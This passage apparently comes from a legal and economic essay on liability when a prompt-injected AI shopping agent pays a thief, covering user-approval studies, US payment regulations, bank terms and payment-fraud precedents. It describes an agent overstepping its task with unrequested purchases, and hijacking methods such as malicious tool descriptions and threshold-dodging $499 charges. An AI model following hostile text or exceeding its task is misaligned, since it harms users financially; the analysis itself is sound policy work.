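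Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested something closer to the kettle case. They gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised, without telling them that the study was about security. Of those who saw only a general notice at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual and 2.7% could describe the attack. In one task, a malicious tool description made an AI travel agent inflate a competitor's price. The share of people who spotted a problem was 7.9% with the general notice and 15% with an alert that interrupted them. In a web search task, the same kind of alert raised the rate from 9.8% to 50%. Li and colleagues attribute the larger increase to search results being easier to check. Technical professionals did slightly worse than other people, so a court shouldn't assume that a programmer who missed an attack was being lazy.

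People also approve actions they can see they never asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. About a third approved a $25 airport lounge pass, and slightly more approved $12 of travel insurance. Another group wrote standing rules in advance, but mostly chose "ask me", and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions put to them. The agent overstepped without being hijacked, however, and some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since a traveller may decide that insurance is a good idea after all.

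The design of the approval prompt greatly affects how often users approve malicious actions. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them on malicious actions. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the malicious actions. With a prompt that repeated the user's original instruction and stated what the action would lead to, they approved 24%. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate actions, 86% instead of 92%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and it was uncertain whether arranging it better helped. Real attacks are much rarer than one in two, so ordinary users would probably be less alert than these volunteers.

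An overcharge may be easier to spot than a bad command, at least for a buyer who knows the usual price. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people completed some tasks themselves and watched recordings of an agent doing others. Everyone who watched the agent deal with an extra item in the shopping cart avoided paying for it, but only a third avoided a trap that relied on disguised information. The groups for each task were small, and the agent was the most cautious of the six tested.

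People get used to warnings as well as approvals. The software workers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make the command's effect clear. But in a 2013 study of more than 25 million browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections and only about a quarter of its warnings about malware and phishing. This supports treating a user who ignores a specific, serious warning differently from one who ignores a routine prompt.

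A user's claim to have been careful may be weak evidence that their checks were adequate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made hidden errors. They were often highly confident while missing the errors, partly because their checks were too general to reveal them. A user could likewise sincerely testify to having checked the payment and still have missed that something was wrong with it.

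### Asking only about payments above $500

Suppose the vendor stops asking users to approve every purchase and asks only about payments above $500. If 1% of the million genuine purchases are that large, users see about 10,100 requests a year, including all 100 hijacked payments. Reading them closely costs about $280 at the original 2.8 cents each, or about $950 if each takes an extra 17 seconds. If users still catch only 20% of the thefts, they prevent $18,000 of loss. Reading the requests now costs less than the loss it prevents, so under Hand's formula a careful user would read them, and a court could fairly reduce the compensation of someone who didn't.

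Users would probably catch more than 20%, because they would have more attention to spare. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe, since someone who has approved hundreds of harmless actions is likely to approve the harmful one too. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits this argument, although nobody in that study tested a $500 threshold.

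The vendor still has good reason to run its own check. Even if users catch 20% of the thefts, the $20,000 check prevents $50,400 of the remaining $72,000 in losses. Thieves could also learn the threshold and ask for $499. Users would see no approval request and bear no blame, but the yearly loss would fall from $90,000 to $49,900. To prevent a thief from taking $499 twice, the vendor would have to apply the threshold to the total spent on an errand instead of to each payment.

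### Relying on an agent by choice

Some people would go further and leave the loss with anyone who chose to use an agent. Herbosch sets out the economic case. Someone who uses an agent voluntarily expects to gain from it and decides how far to trust it. If they bear the losses, they have a reason to choose a good agent, give it suitable tasks and check the results when that is worthwhile. The law would then only need to give developers a reason to tell users the truth about their products, because informed users would buy the safer ones.

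Making the vendor pay for every theft could also be unfair to cautious users. The vendor would raise its fee, so a user with a $100 limit would help pay for the losses of someone with no limit. The vendor could address this by charging less for accounts with a limit, as insurers do for homes with alarms.

Herbosch doesn't accept the no-liability conclusion, because it requires information that users can't get. A developer that can't fully predict how its system will behave can't fully inform anyone else. He thinks strict liability is probably best for highly complex applications, reduced in proportion to the user's own responsibility. The care expected of users should increase as developers give them better information and circumstances let them make better choices. By that standard, the kettle buyer should bear little of the loss if they received only a general warning, and more if they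 ignored a message comparing $60 with $900. Herbosch finds the case for liability even stronger when the victim never chose the system, as with the cousin who sent $300 after the hijacked agent's email.

Approval requests can make users look more in control of their choices than they are. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash, except that the operator takes the blame and protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling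 water level, and the managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters.

A user looking at a button marked "Complete checkout?" is in a similar position. The vendor decides what the request shows and how often it appears, and can learn from its own records that most people approve without reading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Users also have few alternatives. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often make them choose between frequent requests and an automated reviewer they have little or no control over.

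If approving a payment barred the user's claim, a vendor could save $20,000 by replacing its payment check with an approval button. If users caught 13.6% of hijacked payments, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, they would lose nearly $78,000 a year, compared with $27,000 when the vendor runs the check. Courts can avoid rewarding vendors for this switch by counting an approval against the user only when the request clearly showed the amount and the recipient, and the vendor sent few enough requests that a reasonable person would read them.

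## Whether a payment made by a hijacked agent is authorised

A defrauded user will probably call the bank before suing anyone. If the $900 payment counts as unauthorised, US federal law generally limits the user's loss to $50, or sometimes nothing, and the bank must return the rest. If it counts as authorised, the user can lose the whole $900, even if they were careful. Congress wrote these rules in the 1970s with stolen cards and dishonest relatives in mind.

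The Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) covers electronic payments out of a consumer's bank account, including debit card payments. The Truth in Lending Act covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applies EFTA through Regulation E and the Truth in Lending Act through Regulation Z.

### When the money leaves a bank account

*§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets the limits on a user's liability for bank accounts. They depend on how quickly the user reports the loss or theft of an "access device", which means a card, code or other way into the account. A user who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft is liable for at most $50. A user who takes longer can be liable for up to $500, but the amount above $50 can only cover later payments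 that a prompt report would have prevented. If a theft appears on a statement, the user has 60 days after the bank sends the statement to report it. After that, the user has unlimited liability for further thefts that a report would have stopped.

The rule is more generous to the user if no access device was lost or stolen. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, explains that the user then owes nothing for unauthorised payments up to the 60th day. A hijacking may well fall under this rule, since the agent still has the login and the card is still in the user's wallet. The table shows how the limits apply to the kettle thief, assuming the payments count as unauthorised.

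| What happens | User's loss |
|---|---|
| The thief steals the login and takes $900. The user reports it within two business days of finding out. | $50 |
| The user knows about the stolen login but waits. The thief takes $900 at once and $900 a week later. | $500 |
| The thief takes $900 without stealing a login or card. The user reports it within 60 days of the statement. | $0 |
| As above, but the user never reports it, and the thief takes another $900 after the 60 days. | $900 |

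A customer's carelessness doesn't change these liability limits. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* gives the example of writing a PIN on a debit card, which may be negligent under state law but doesn't affect the limits. A bank therefore can't reduce the refund on the ground that the user set no spending limit, though a vendor might try that argument in a negligence suit.

*Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade body for American retail banks, points out that the bank also has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised. The bank must investigate promptly and reasonably. The CFPB once found that a financial institution had broken this rule by rejecting claims merely because the customers had bought from the same merchant before. That finding would help a customer whose hijacked agent bought a kettle from a shop the customer often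 uses.

Some payments fall outside Regulation E. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* lists wire transfers and cheques among the exceptions, and the Consumer Bankers Association thinks it is uncertain whether the regulation covers cryptocurrency. Because the thief's message tells the agent how to pay, a thief who knows the rules could ask for a type of payment that the user will struggle to recover.

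### Access given and access stolen

CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. However, if the consumer gave someone the access device, that person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them.

Two official interpretations explain how the exception works. Under the first, a consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given. If a consumer lends his sister a debit card to buy a $60 kettle and she spends $900, he bears the loss. Under the second, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. If a caller pretends to be from the bank and talks a consumer into revealing a PIN,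 the bank bears the loss.

Lawyers noticed the conflict between these rules before AI agents could make purchases. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) says the fraud interpretation contradicts the regulation's wording. According to an article in the National Law Review, the statute's plain language treats payments by anyone the consumer gave access to as authorised, and the fraud exception comes from the regulators. A bank might therefore ask a court to disregard the exception, particularly since the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute. But the Federal Reserve adopted the same exception when it was in charge of the rules, so banks have long worked with it.

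Both interpretations assume that the person with access is either someone the consumer trusted or a criminal. In the kettle case, the criminal acted through an agent that the user trusted.

### Who initiated the kettle payment

The agent itself can't be the "person other than the consumer" in Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised transfer, because the regulation limits "person" to human beings and organisations. The remaining parties who could have initiated the payment are the user, the vendor and the thief.

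A bank would prefer to say that the user initiated the payment with a piece of software, just as people pay with a phone. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, lends this some support. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, and it allows two such programs to form a contract even if no human knew about it. The Ninth Circuit viewed Perplexity's assistant as its user's tool, which may help a user against the shop but could hurt the same user in a dispute with the bank. If tricking the agent is the same as tricking the user, the bank can compare the theft to a scam in which the victim sends the money personally. EFTA generally doesn't require a refund for that kind of scam.

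However, UETA deals mainly with whether electronic contracts and records are valid, and it doesn't define an unauthorised payment under federal law. Also, unlike the victim of an ordinary scam, the user never agreed to pay $900, even by mistake.

The second possibility is that the vendor initiated the payment. The vendor is an organisation, so it can be a "person", and the user gave it access to the account. It then resembles the sister with the borrowed card, and the user bears the $900. Oddly, the answer could depend on where the software runs. A vendor that keeps the login on its own servers has clearly received an access device, but if the agent runs entirely on the user's computer, the vendor may have received nothing.

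The third possibility is that the thief initiated the payment, which would make it unauthorised. The thief chose the amount and the recipient, had no authority from the user, and was the only person who wanted the payment to happen. One of the CFPB's examples supports this. The CFPB classes a debit card payment as unauthorised when a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and uses its mobile wallet to make the payment. The fraudster could do this without learning the card number, by controlling the wallet.

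A bank would reply that the kettle thief sent the agent a false message rather than breaking into it, and that the agent paid in the usual way. Suppose the user gives a housekeeper a debit card and a con man persuades the housekeeper to pay him $900. The housekeeper exceeded the user's instructions by making the payment, so under the first interpretation the user would probably bear the loss. A court would have to decide whether a hijacked agent is more like the hacked phone or the deceived housekeeper.

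The phone seems the better comparison. The first interpretation makes sense for people because a consumer can judge whether a relative or housekeeper is trustworthy, and can confront them afterwards. A user doesn't know nearly as well how an agent will react to hostile text. Still, a judge who reads the definition narrowly could reasonably reach the opposite result. The Consumer Bankers Association treats the effect of a compromised agent as an open question.

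The result is much clearer if the thief uses the agent only to steal payment details, as in the earlier example of tool substitution, and then makes the payment without it. The CFPB gives a similar example, in which a fraudster hacks a company to get account details that a consumer shared with it. A user's refund could therefore depend on which method the thief used, and most users will have no way to find that out.

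A user who approves the payment could also lose the refund. If the agent shows "$900 to a payment partner" and the user taps "approve", the bank has a strong argument that the user authorised it. In the experiments on approval prompts, users miss most bad actions, so a vendor that adds a prompt may prevent a few thefts but weaken the refund claims of everyone who taps "approve".

### When the user pays by credit card

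Suppose instead that the user gave the agent a credit card, and the thief collects the $900 as a merchant. Under CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder can owe at most $50 for unauthorised use, and owes nothing if the thief used only the card number and other details printed on the card for an online purchase. The cardholder can owe that $50 only for what the thief obtains before the cardholder notifies the card company, and there is no two-day deadline for notifying it. America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser*, from a trade body whose members issue cards, criticises this protection as much wider than Regulation E's.

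Regulation Z has the same pair of interpretations, but the one on fraud is broader. It covers a person who obtained the card by fraud "or otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud or robbery". The kettle thief never obtained the card, so the quoted words fit a hijacking much better than anything in Regulation E. The user would still have to persuade a court that the thief initiated the transaction.

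The credit card rule is less favourable in another respect: for a charge to count as unauthorised, the person using the card must lack "apparent" authority as well as actual authority. Apparent authority exists when a cardholder's behaviour reasonably leads others to believe that someone may use the card, even if the cardholder privately told them not to. State law determines when it exists. A federal appeals court opinion on FindLaw quotes an earlier decision, *Towers World Airways* (1991), as saying that courts must rely on general agency law here. The company in *Towers* had let a pilot charge fuel for some flights, and it had to pay when he charged fuel for others too. However, the trial court in *Crestar Bank, N.A. v. Cheevers* held that there can be no apparent authority when a card changes hands through theft, loss or fraud.

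A card company could compare the agent to the pilot, since the user chose to give it the card. The user could answer that, unlike the pilot, the agent did not choose to exceed its authority, and that the thief had no authority.

The requirement that the cardholder received no benefit could also make it harder for users to dispute a charge. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a Connecticut case in which a man received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. He couldn't claim that later charges were unauthorised, because he had benefited. A thief might therefore send the user a cheap kettle along with the $900 charge, so that the card company could argue that the user benefited too.

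Credit card users can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, whether or not the payment was authorised. The OCC, the federal regulator of national banks, says in *What do I do if I dispute a charge* that the bank must receive a written dispute within 60 days of sending the first bill that shows the error. Cardholders may also be able to raise against the card company any contract claim they have against the merchant, but Regulation Z excludes tort claims, so they couldn't use this right to complain that the shop was careless with its scripts.

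A cautious user should therefore give an agent a credit card instead of a debit card or a bank login. With a credit card, the user has a better argument that the payment was unauthorised, and another remedy if that argument fails.

### What the banks' new terms can change

Several large American banks have rewritten their terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do. Citi (2026) added a section on third-party AI agents to its online banking agreement in November. The section covers agents that use Citi's website or app, so it doesn't seem to apply to an agent that only types a card number into a shop's checkout. It also excludes AI tools that Citi provides.

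Citi cautions customers against using outside agents. If a customer uses one anyway, the bank will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". If the login then leaks to other people or agents, Citi will also treat whatever they do with it as authorised. The bank disclaims any duty to investigate, even when an agent's actions conflict with the customer's instructions. It also makes customers responsible for an agent's mistakes and for actions that exceed its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". Citi's sentence on leaked logins does not include that exception.

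Leaving out the exception probably makes little legal difference, because EFTA forbids any agreement in which a consumer waives a right under the Act. The CFPB says a bank breaks the law by trying to restrict those rights by contract. If a thief hacks the vendor, takes the customer's login and empties the account, the payment is unauthorised under the CFPB's examples, and Citi can't change that by calling it authorised. The bank also can't contract out of its duty to investigate when a customer reports an unauthorised payment.

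Citi's terms could matter more when the agent itself makes the payment. The bank can argue that the customer is confirming the agent's authority rather than giving up a right, and the CFPB accepts that a consumer may really have given a third party authority. But Regulation E refers to actual authority, which depends on what the user told the agent, and this user asked for a $60 kettle. Telling the bank that everything the agent does is authorised looks more like evidence of apparent authority, which matters under Regulation Z but isn't part of Regulation E's definition.

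Wells Fargo's terms took effect on 24 November. The bank warns in its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), that it may treat an agent's requests as if they came directly from the customer. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the full agreement as treating an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". The word "initiated" goes further than Citi's wording. If the customer initiated the payment, it can't be unauthorised under Regulation E, whatever authority the agent had. A court might well see this wording as an attempt to waive the customer's rights by redefining what happened.

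The new terms resemble Wells Fargo's existing terms for human delegates. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for a delegate's transactions that the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits this. PNC and Citizens are also tightening their rules on agents, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

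Even an unenforceable term can save a bank money if customers believe it. If 70 of the 100 hijacked users in the invented example believe the term and don't claim, the vendor's payment check, which costs $20,000, would save the banks only $18,900 in refunds. The banks would then have no financial reason to press the vendor to run it.

Under EFTA, a customer who wins an individual lawsuit can recover up to $1,000 in addition to the loss, plus lawyers' fees, which makes a $900 claim more practical than a negligence claim for the same amount. But Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration and bars class actions, so one customer's success may do little to help others.

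### Why banks are keeping agents out

Some banks also try to block agents. Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026) reported in October that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions on its platforms, though customers can share read-only data through certain approved services. JPMorgan Chase announced that it would block agents from client accounts. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it works out who is liable for their payments, and it wants a human to approve any money leaving an account. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes the common position as letting agents see accounts but not move money on their own.

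These limits don't stop everyone. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that large banks have detected agents inside customers' accounts, often after a customer gave the agent a username and password. Citi's new terms appear to be written for these customers.

Banks would have a reason to keep agents out even if hijacking were impossible, because they profit from money that customers leave in low-interest accounts. Albu notes that lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest. The concern about liability is still real, since a bank may have to refund a $900 payment that looked normal because the bank never saw the request for a $60 kettle.

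The main difficulty for customers is that the terms require them to monitor the agent, which they are bad at. Citi makes the customer responsible for this and for ensuring that the agent's actions are accurate, but Li and colleagues found that people who have had only a general warning rarely notice a compromised agent. Customers can't negotiate better terms either. Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium, who included consumer advocates, banks and technology companies, suggested that consumers rarely read such contracts and couldn't obtain significant protection through them. They also doubted that many consumers would bring small claims against agent vendors, whose terms usually require arbitration.

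Regulators have largely left open whether a payment made by a hijacked agent is authorised. In January, the Consumer Bankers Association wrote that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on agent payments and had shown no intention of doing so soon. The CFPB's answers about hacked phones and stolen logins date from 2021. In 2023, it joined three other federal bodies in warning that companies' use of automated systems could break existing consumer law, but that warning doesn't settle the question.

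The association thinks new legislation is unlikely and may be unnecessary. It suggests that the industry write private rules binding everyone involved, as the card networks did when they promised cardholders zero liability for unauthorised payments. Its members would have to pay many of the refunds, so it has an interest in keeping the rules private. But it concedes that, under current law, consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes.

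If courts treated hijacked payments as unauthorised, banks would have both a reason and the means to make agents safer. An agent that can't reach people's accounts is of little use for shopping, so a bank could require vendors to check payments before it lets their agents in. This would be easier than having thousands of shops negotiate with each vendor. But banks might instead block all agents, since they would bear the losses and gain little from the convenience. In the invented example, the vendor's check and the remaining thefts together cost 4.7 cents a purchase, so blocking the agent does more harm than good whenever delegating a purchase is worth more than that to the user. Competition for customers might discourage blocking, but much less if the biggest banks all adopt the same policy.

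### Companies that accept agents

ChatGPT Wallet asks the user to approve every purchase. According to Wagman, OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to the merchant and preserve users' existing card protection. OpenAI currently takes no share of the payments, so it has no direct financial reason to steer users towards a purchase.

Approval protects the user if the wallet displays the true amount and recipient and the user reads them. But if the user approves $900 by mistake, the payment will probably count as authorised, and under OpenAI's terms the user has to rely on the card company. A credit card user could still dispute the charge because the kettle never arrived. If the wallet showed $60 and the thief took $900, the user would have a good claim that the larger payment was unauthorised.

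A wallet provider might owe the refund itself. Regulation E covers banks and any company that gives a consumer a means of access to an account and agrees to provide electronic payment services. The CFPB has explained that a payment company with a mobile wallet can qualify, and must then investigate errors and respect the limits on consumers' losses. An agent vendor with its own wallet could also qualify, depending on how the wallet works. The loss would then fall on the company best able to compare the payment with the user's request.

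American Express accepts more of the risk by offering purchase protection for transactions made by agents. It is well placed to do so because it usually issues the card and runs the network that merchants use, so it has contracts with both the cardholder and the merchant. A card company that pays for agents' errors has a reason to be selective about which agents it supports. It can also spread the cost over all its cardholders, whereas a single user would pay the whole $900.

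### European and British rules

The EU's second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 are very similar. Under both, the bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer has up to 13 months to report it. If someone used a lost or stolen card or login, the customer may have to bear the first €50 of the loss, or £35 in Britain.

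Carelessness matters more there than in the United States. A customer who is grossly negligent in protecting a password can lose the whole amount. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough, but a bank could argue that pasting a password into a conversation with an agent was grossly negligent. The same argument wouldn't help an American bank under Regulation E.

European and British rules also make some hijackings harder. For most online payments, the bank must obtain two kinds of proof that the customer is present, such as a password and a fingerprint, and link the approval to the specific amount and recipient. An agent holding only a card number couldn't send $900 to a stranger unless the user approved that payment or an exemption applied, such as those for small sums or trusted recipients. As in the United States, a user who approves the $900 payment has probably authorised it, so any refund would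 depend on separate rules for people tricked into paying.

The most useful difference concerns companies that start payments from accounts held at other banks. They must have a licence and carry insurance or a similar guarantee. If one of them makes an unauthorised payment, the customer's bank refunds the customer, then recovers the money from the company if the company is liable. An agent vendor with such a licence could argue that its software worked as designed and that the shop's page was at fault, but the user would already have been repaid. If the vendor lost that argument, it would bear the $900 loss and so have a reason to pay for the $20,000 check.

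## How liability rules for payment fraud changed security spending

There is hardly any evidence yet of how agent vendors behave when they have to pay for hijackings. Payment fraud offers the closest test, because several countries have moved its losses from one party to another. In both kinds of theft, a criminal who can't be made to pay takes money through a chain of companies, more than one of which could have stopped it. In the best-documented cases, the companies that took on the losses did more to prevent fraud, and the fraud covered by the rule fell, though some of it seems to have moved to payments the rule didn't cover.

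### Cash machines in Britain and America

Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the oldest comparison, describes how British and American banks treated customers who denied making a cash withdrawal. After an American court believed a customer over her bank's experts, the Federal Reserve required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was committing fraud. British banks insisted their systems were never at fault, and told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have taken the money.

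Customers could have prevented few of these thefts. Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found that most fraud came from badly installed systems and poor management, and some of it from the banks' own staff. He estimated that a bank with 50,000 employees that handed out cards and PINs through its branches could expect about two thefts of cards and PINs by staff every working day. A dishonest clerk would typically use the card near the victim's home, which British banks took as evidence that the cardholder had been careless.

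According to Anderson, the American rule encouraged banks to invest in encryption and video cameras. A camera is especially useful to a bank that has to prove who made a withdrawal. In Britain, bank staff knew they were unlikely to be caught committing fraud, and the banks had no central record of complaints in which a pattern might have shown up. In June 1992, a government minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day, or one in 1.5 million. That estimate rose in stages to one in 34,000 under pressure from a lawsuit by hundreds of customers. Anderson's own guess was one in 10,000. The banks had little reason to count losses they weren't paying for, and agent vendors are in much the same position today.

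Anderson had no comparable fraud totals for the two countries, and the customers suing the British banks had hired him as an expert. American banks also had obvious security gaps. At least 1,000 of them processed their own transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 of these processing centres had installed the secure hardware the card networks expected. Anderson later wrote in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that American banks spent less on security than European banks but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. If he was right, a higher security budget isn't good evidence that a liability rule is working.

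### Chip cards and the move online

The American cash-machine rule put the loss on the bank, which also ran most of the system. Counterfeit cards were harder to deal with because both the bank and the shop had to act. A thief can copy the fixed data on a magnetic stripe onto a blank card, while a chip produces a new code for each purchase. The chip helps only if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that reads it.

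Before October 2015, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in an American shop, so a shop that bought a new terminal was mostly saving the bank's money. The card networks then changed their rules so that the loss fell on whichever side hadn't adopted chips. If the customer's card had a chip and the shop still swiped the magnetic stripe, the shop's bank paid and could pass the cost on to the shop. If both sides had upgraded, the issuing bank still paid.

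Many shops responded by upgrading their terminals. Visa counted fewer than 400,000 American locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and more than three million by the end of 2018. It reported that counterfeit fraud at upgraded shops was 76% lower than in 2015. Visa had promoted the change, but its figure is plausible because a copied stripe is of little use at a terminal that requires a chip. The card networks gave petrol stations longer to comply because pumps were expensive to replace. They postponed that deadline twice, finally to April 2021, and many stations put off upgrading.

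Thieves could still use stolen card numbers online, where no terminal reads the chip. A Federal Reserve study found that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, most of it online, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Total card fraud went up, but online shopping was growing quickly, so some of the increase would have happened anyway, and nobody can say exactly how much fraud the chips pushed online. A rule that made shops protect their `checkout` tools could have a similar result if thieves went back to manipulating agents with hostile text.

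### Britain makes banks refund people who were tricked

Chip cards did not protect people who sent money to a thief themselves. In what British regulators call authorised push payment fraud, the victim approves a bank transfer because a criminal has lied about who will receive it or what it is for. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023.

Until October 2024, refunds depended on a voluntary code. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that banks in the code repaid 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while other banks repaid 17%. The bank that received the stolen money generally paid nothing, though it was often in a good position to act. Thieves collect the money through "mule" accounts, which other people open for them or lend to them, and only the receiving bank can monitor activity in those accounts.

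The Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees Britain's payment networks, made refunds compulsory from 7 October 2024. The customer's bank must normally repay the victim within five business days, up to £85,000 a claim, and recovers half from the receiving bank. It may deduct an excess of up to £100. It can refuse a customer who, through gross negligence, breached the "consumer standard of caution", which requires customers to heed specific warnings, report the scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to involve the police. Banks can't apply the standard or the excess to customers whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

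This would help a British kettle buyer who tapped "approve". Suppose the thief took £900 by domestic bank transfer. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank would have to refund it under the ordinary rules. If the approval made it authorised, the buyer could argue that the money went to someone they never meant to pay, and would get back at least £800. The rule was written for cases where a criminal deceives a person, so a bank might object that this criminal deceived software. But the dispute over authorisation would involve much less money than in the United States.

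The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics, a consultancy, to find out whether the rule had worked. Frontier collected data from 23 banks and payment companies and interviewed many of them. Since 2023, most had improved their monitoring of payments, and many had added targeted warnings, payment holds or specialist teams. One company outside the old code told Frontier that its new liability had prompted a review led by its chief executive, followed by new detection software, and that its losses were about 50% below forecast. Banks that already gave refunds were more likely to say that the rule had sped up existing plans. The clearest change at these banks was in the search for mule accounts, where their liability was new.

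Frontier estimates that the industry spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, including £31 million to £42 million on detecting and preventing fraud. The value of the scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, from its 2023 level. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116. Banks refunded 65% of losses, up from 54%, but the total they refunded stayed the same because there was less fraud.

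The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a higher reimbursement rate, with banks returning 88% of the money, or £316 million, in the first 18 months. That percentage excludes claims that the banks judged ineligible, whereas Frontier's includes many of them.

The rule applied to every bank at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group to compare them with. It instead looked at whether fraud fell most where the new liability was greatest. The table compares the five companies with the highest fraud rates before the rule and the five with the lowest, measuring fraud as a share of all payments.

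| Type of fraud | Five highest rates before | Five lowest rates before |
|---|---|---|
| Money received from victims | Fell by 52% to 94% | Fell by up to 23%, or not at all |
| Money sent by victims | Fell by 43% to 88% | Ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise |

The pattern is consistent with liability driving the improvement, but doesn't prove it. Companies with unusually bad figures in one year tend to have better ones later regardless of the law, and weak companies have more easy improvements left to make. Several companies said in interviews that they had invested to avoid paying refunds, which makes the liability explanation more convincing.

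From October 2023, the regulator also published how much fraud each large banking group's customers suffered and how much the group refunded. Banks used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, but Frontier found little sign that publication changed what they did or that customers left the worst performers. On this evidence, publishing how often each agent follows instructions in hostile text wouldn't do much to make vendors spend more on security unless they also had to pay for the losses.

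The benefits shrink if we count fraud outside the rule. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, and losses from international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Subtracting the extra spending from the £73 million fall in fraud gives a net gain of £17 million to £29 million a year. Frontier then adds £18 million for scams that victims hadn't yet reported and subtracts the whole £39 million rise in international scams, which gives a result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

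Frontier thinks the true figure is probably positive, because scams would likely have grown without the rule. Frontier may be right, but the estimate covers only the first year and depends heavily on how much of the international increase the rule caused. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the rule also excludes, rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the regulator settled the policy.

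### Singapore's fixed order

British banks have to refund victims even if the banks' security was good. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, makes a company pay only if it missed a listed duty. The bank or payment company bears the whole loss if it missed any of its duties. If it met them all but the mobile phone company missed one of its own, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

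Before Singapore adopted its Shared Responsibility Framework, refunds depended largely on goodwill. In late 2021, scammers sending text messages that posed as the Singaporean bank OCBC took about S$13.7 million from about 790 customers, and the bank chose to repay them all. The framework requires banks to impose a 12-hour cooling-off period after a customer activates a new digital security token, send instant payment alerts, and offer a "kill switch" that lets customers freeze their accounts. Banks must also watch for accounts that are being emptied rapidly. Phone companies must block text messages with unapproved sender names and filter out known malicious links.

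A list like this means the victim does not have to prove what reasonable care required. It also tells companies in advance what to spend money on, which is the advantage Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa saw in regulation. But a bank that has met every duty gains nothing under this rule by doing more, even if it knows a cheap way to stop a new kind of theft.

The effect of Singapore's framework on spending is hard to isolate because the country's banks had already adopted several of the measures after the OCBC thefts, under pressure from the regulator. The framework also covers only phishing in which a customer enters login details on a fake website and a thief uses them. It doesn't cover payments that victims make themselves, which occurred in more than four out of five scams in 2024, according to Singapore's police. It probably wouldn't cover a hijacked agent either, since the user never types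 a password into a fake site.

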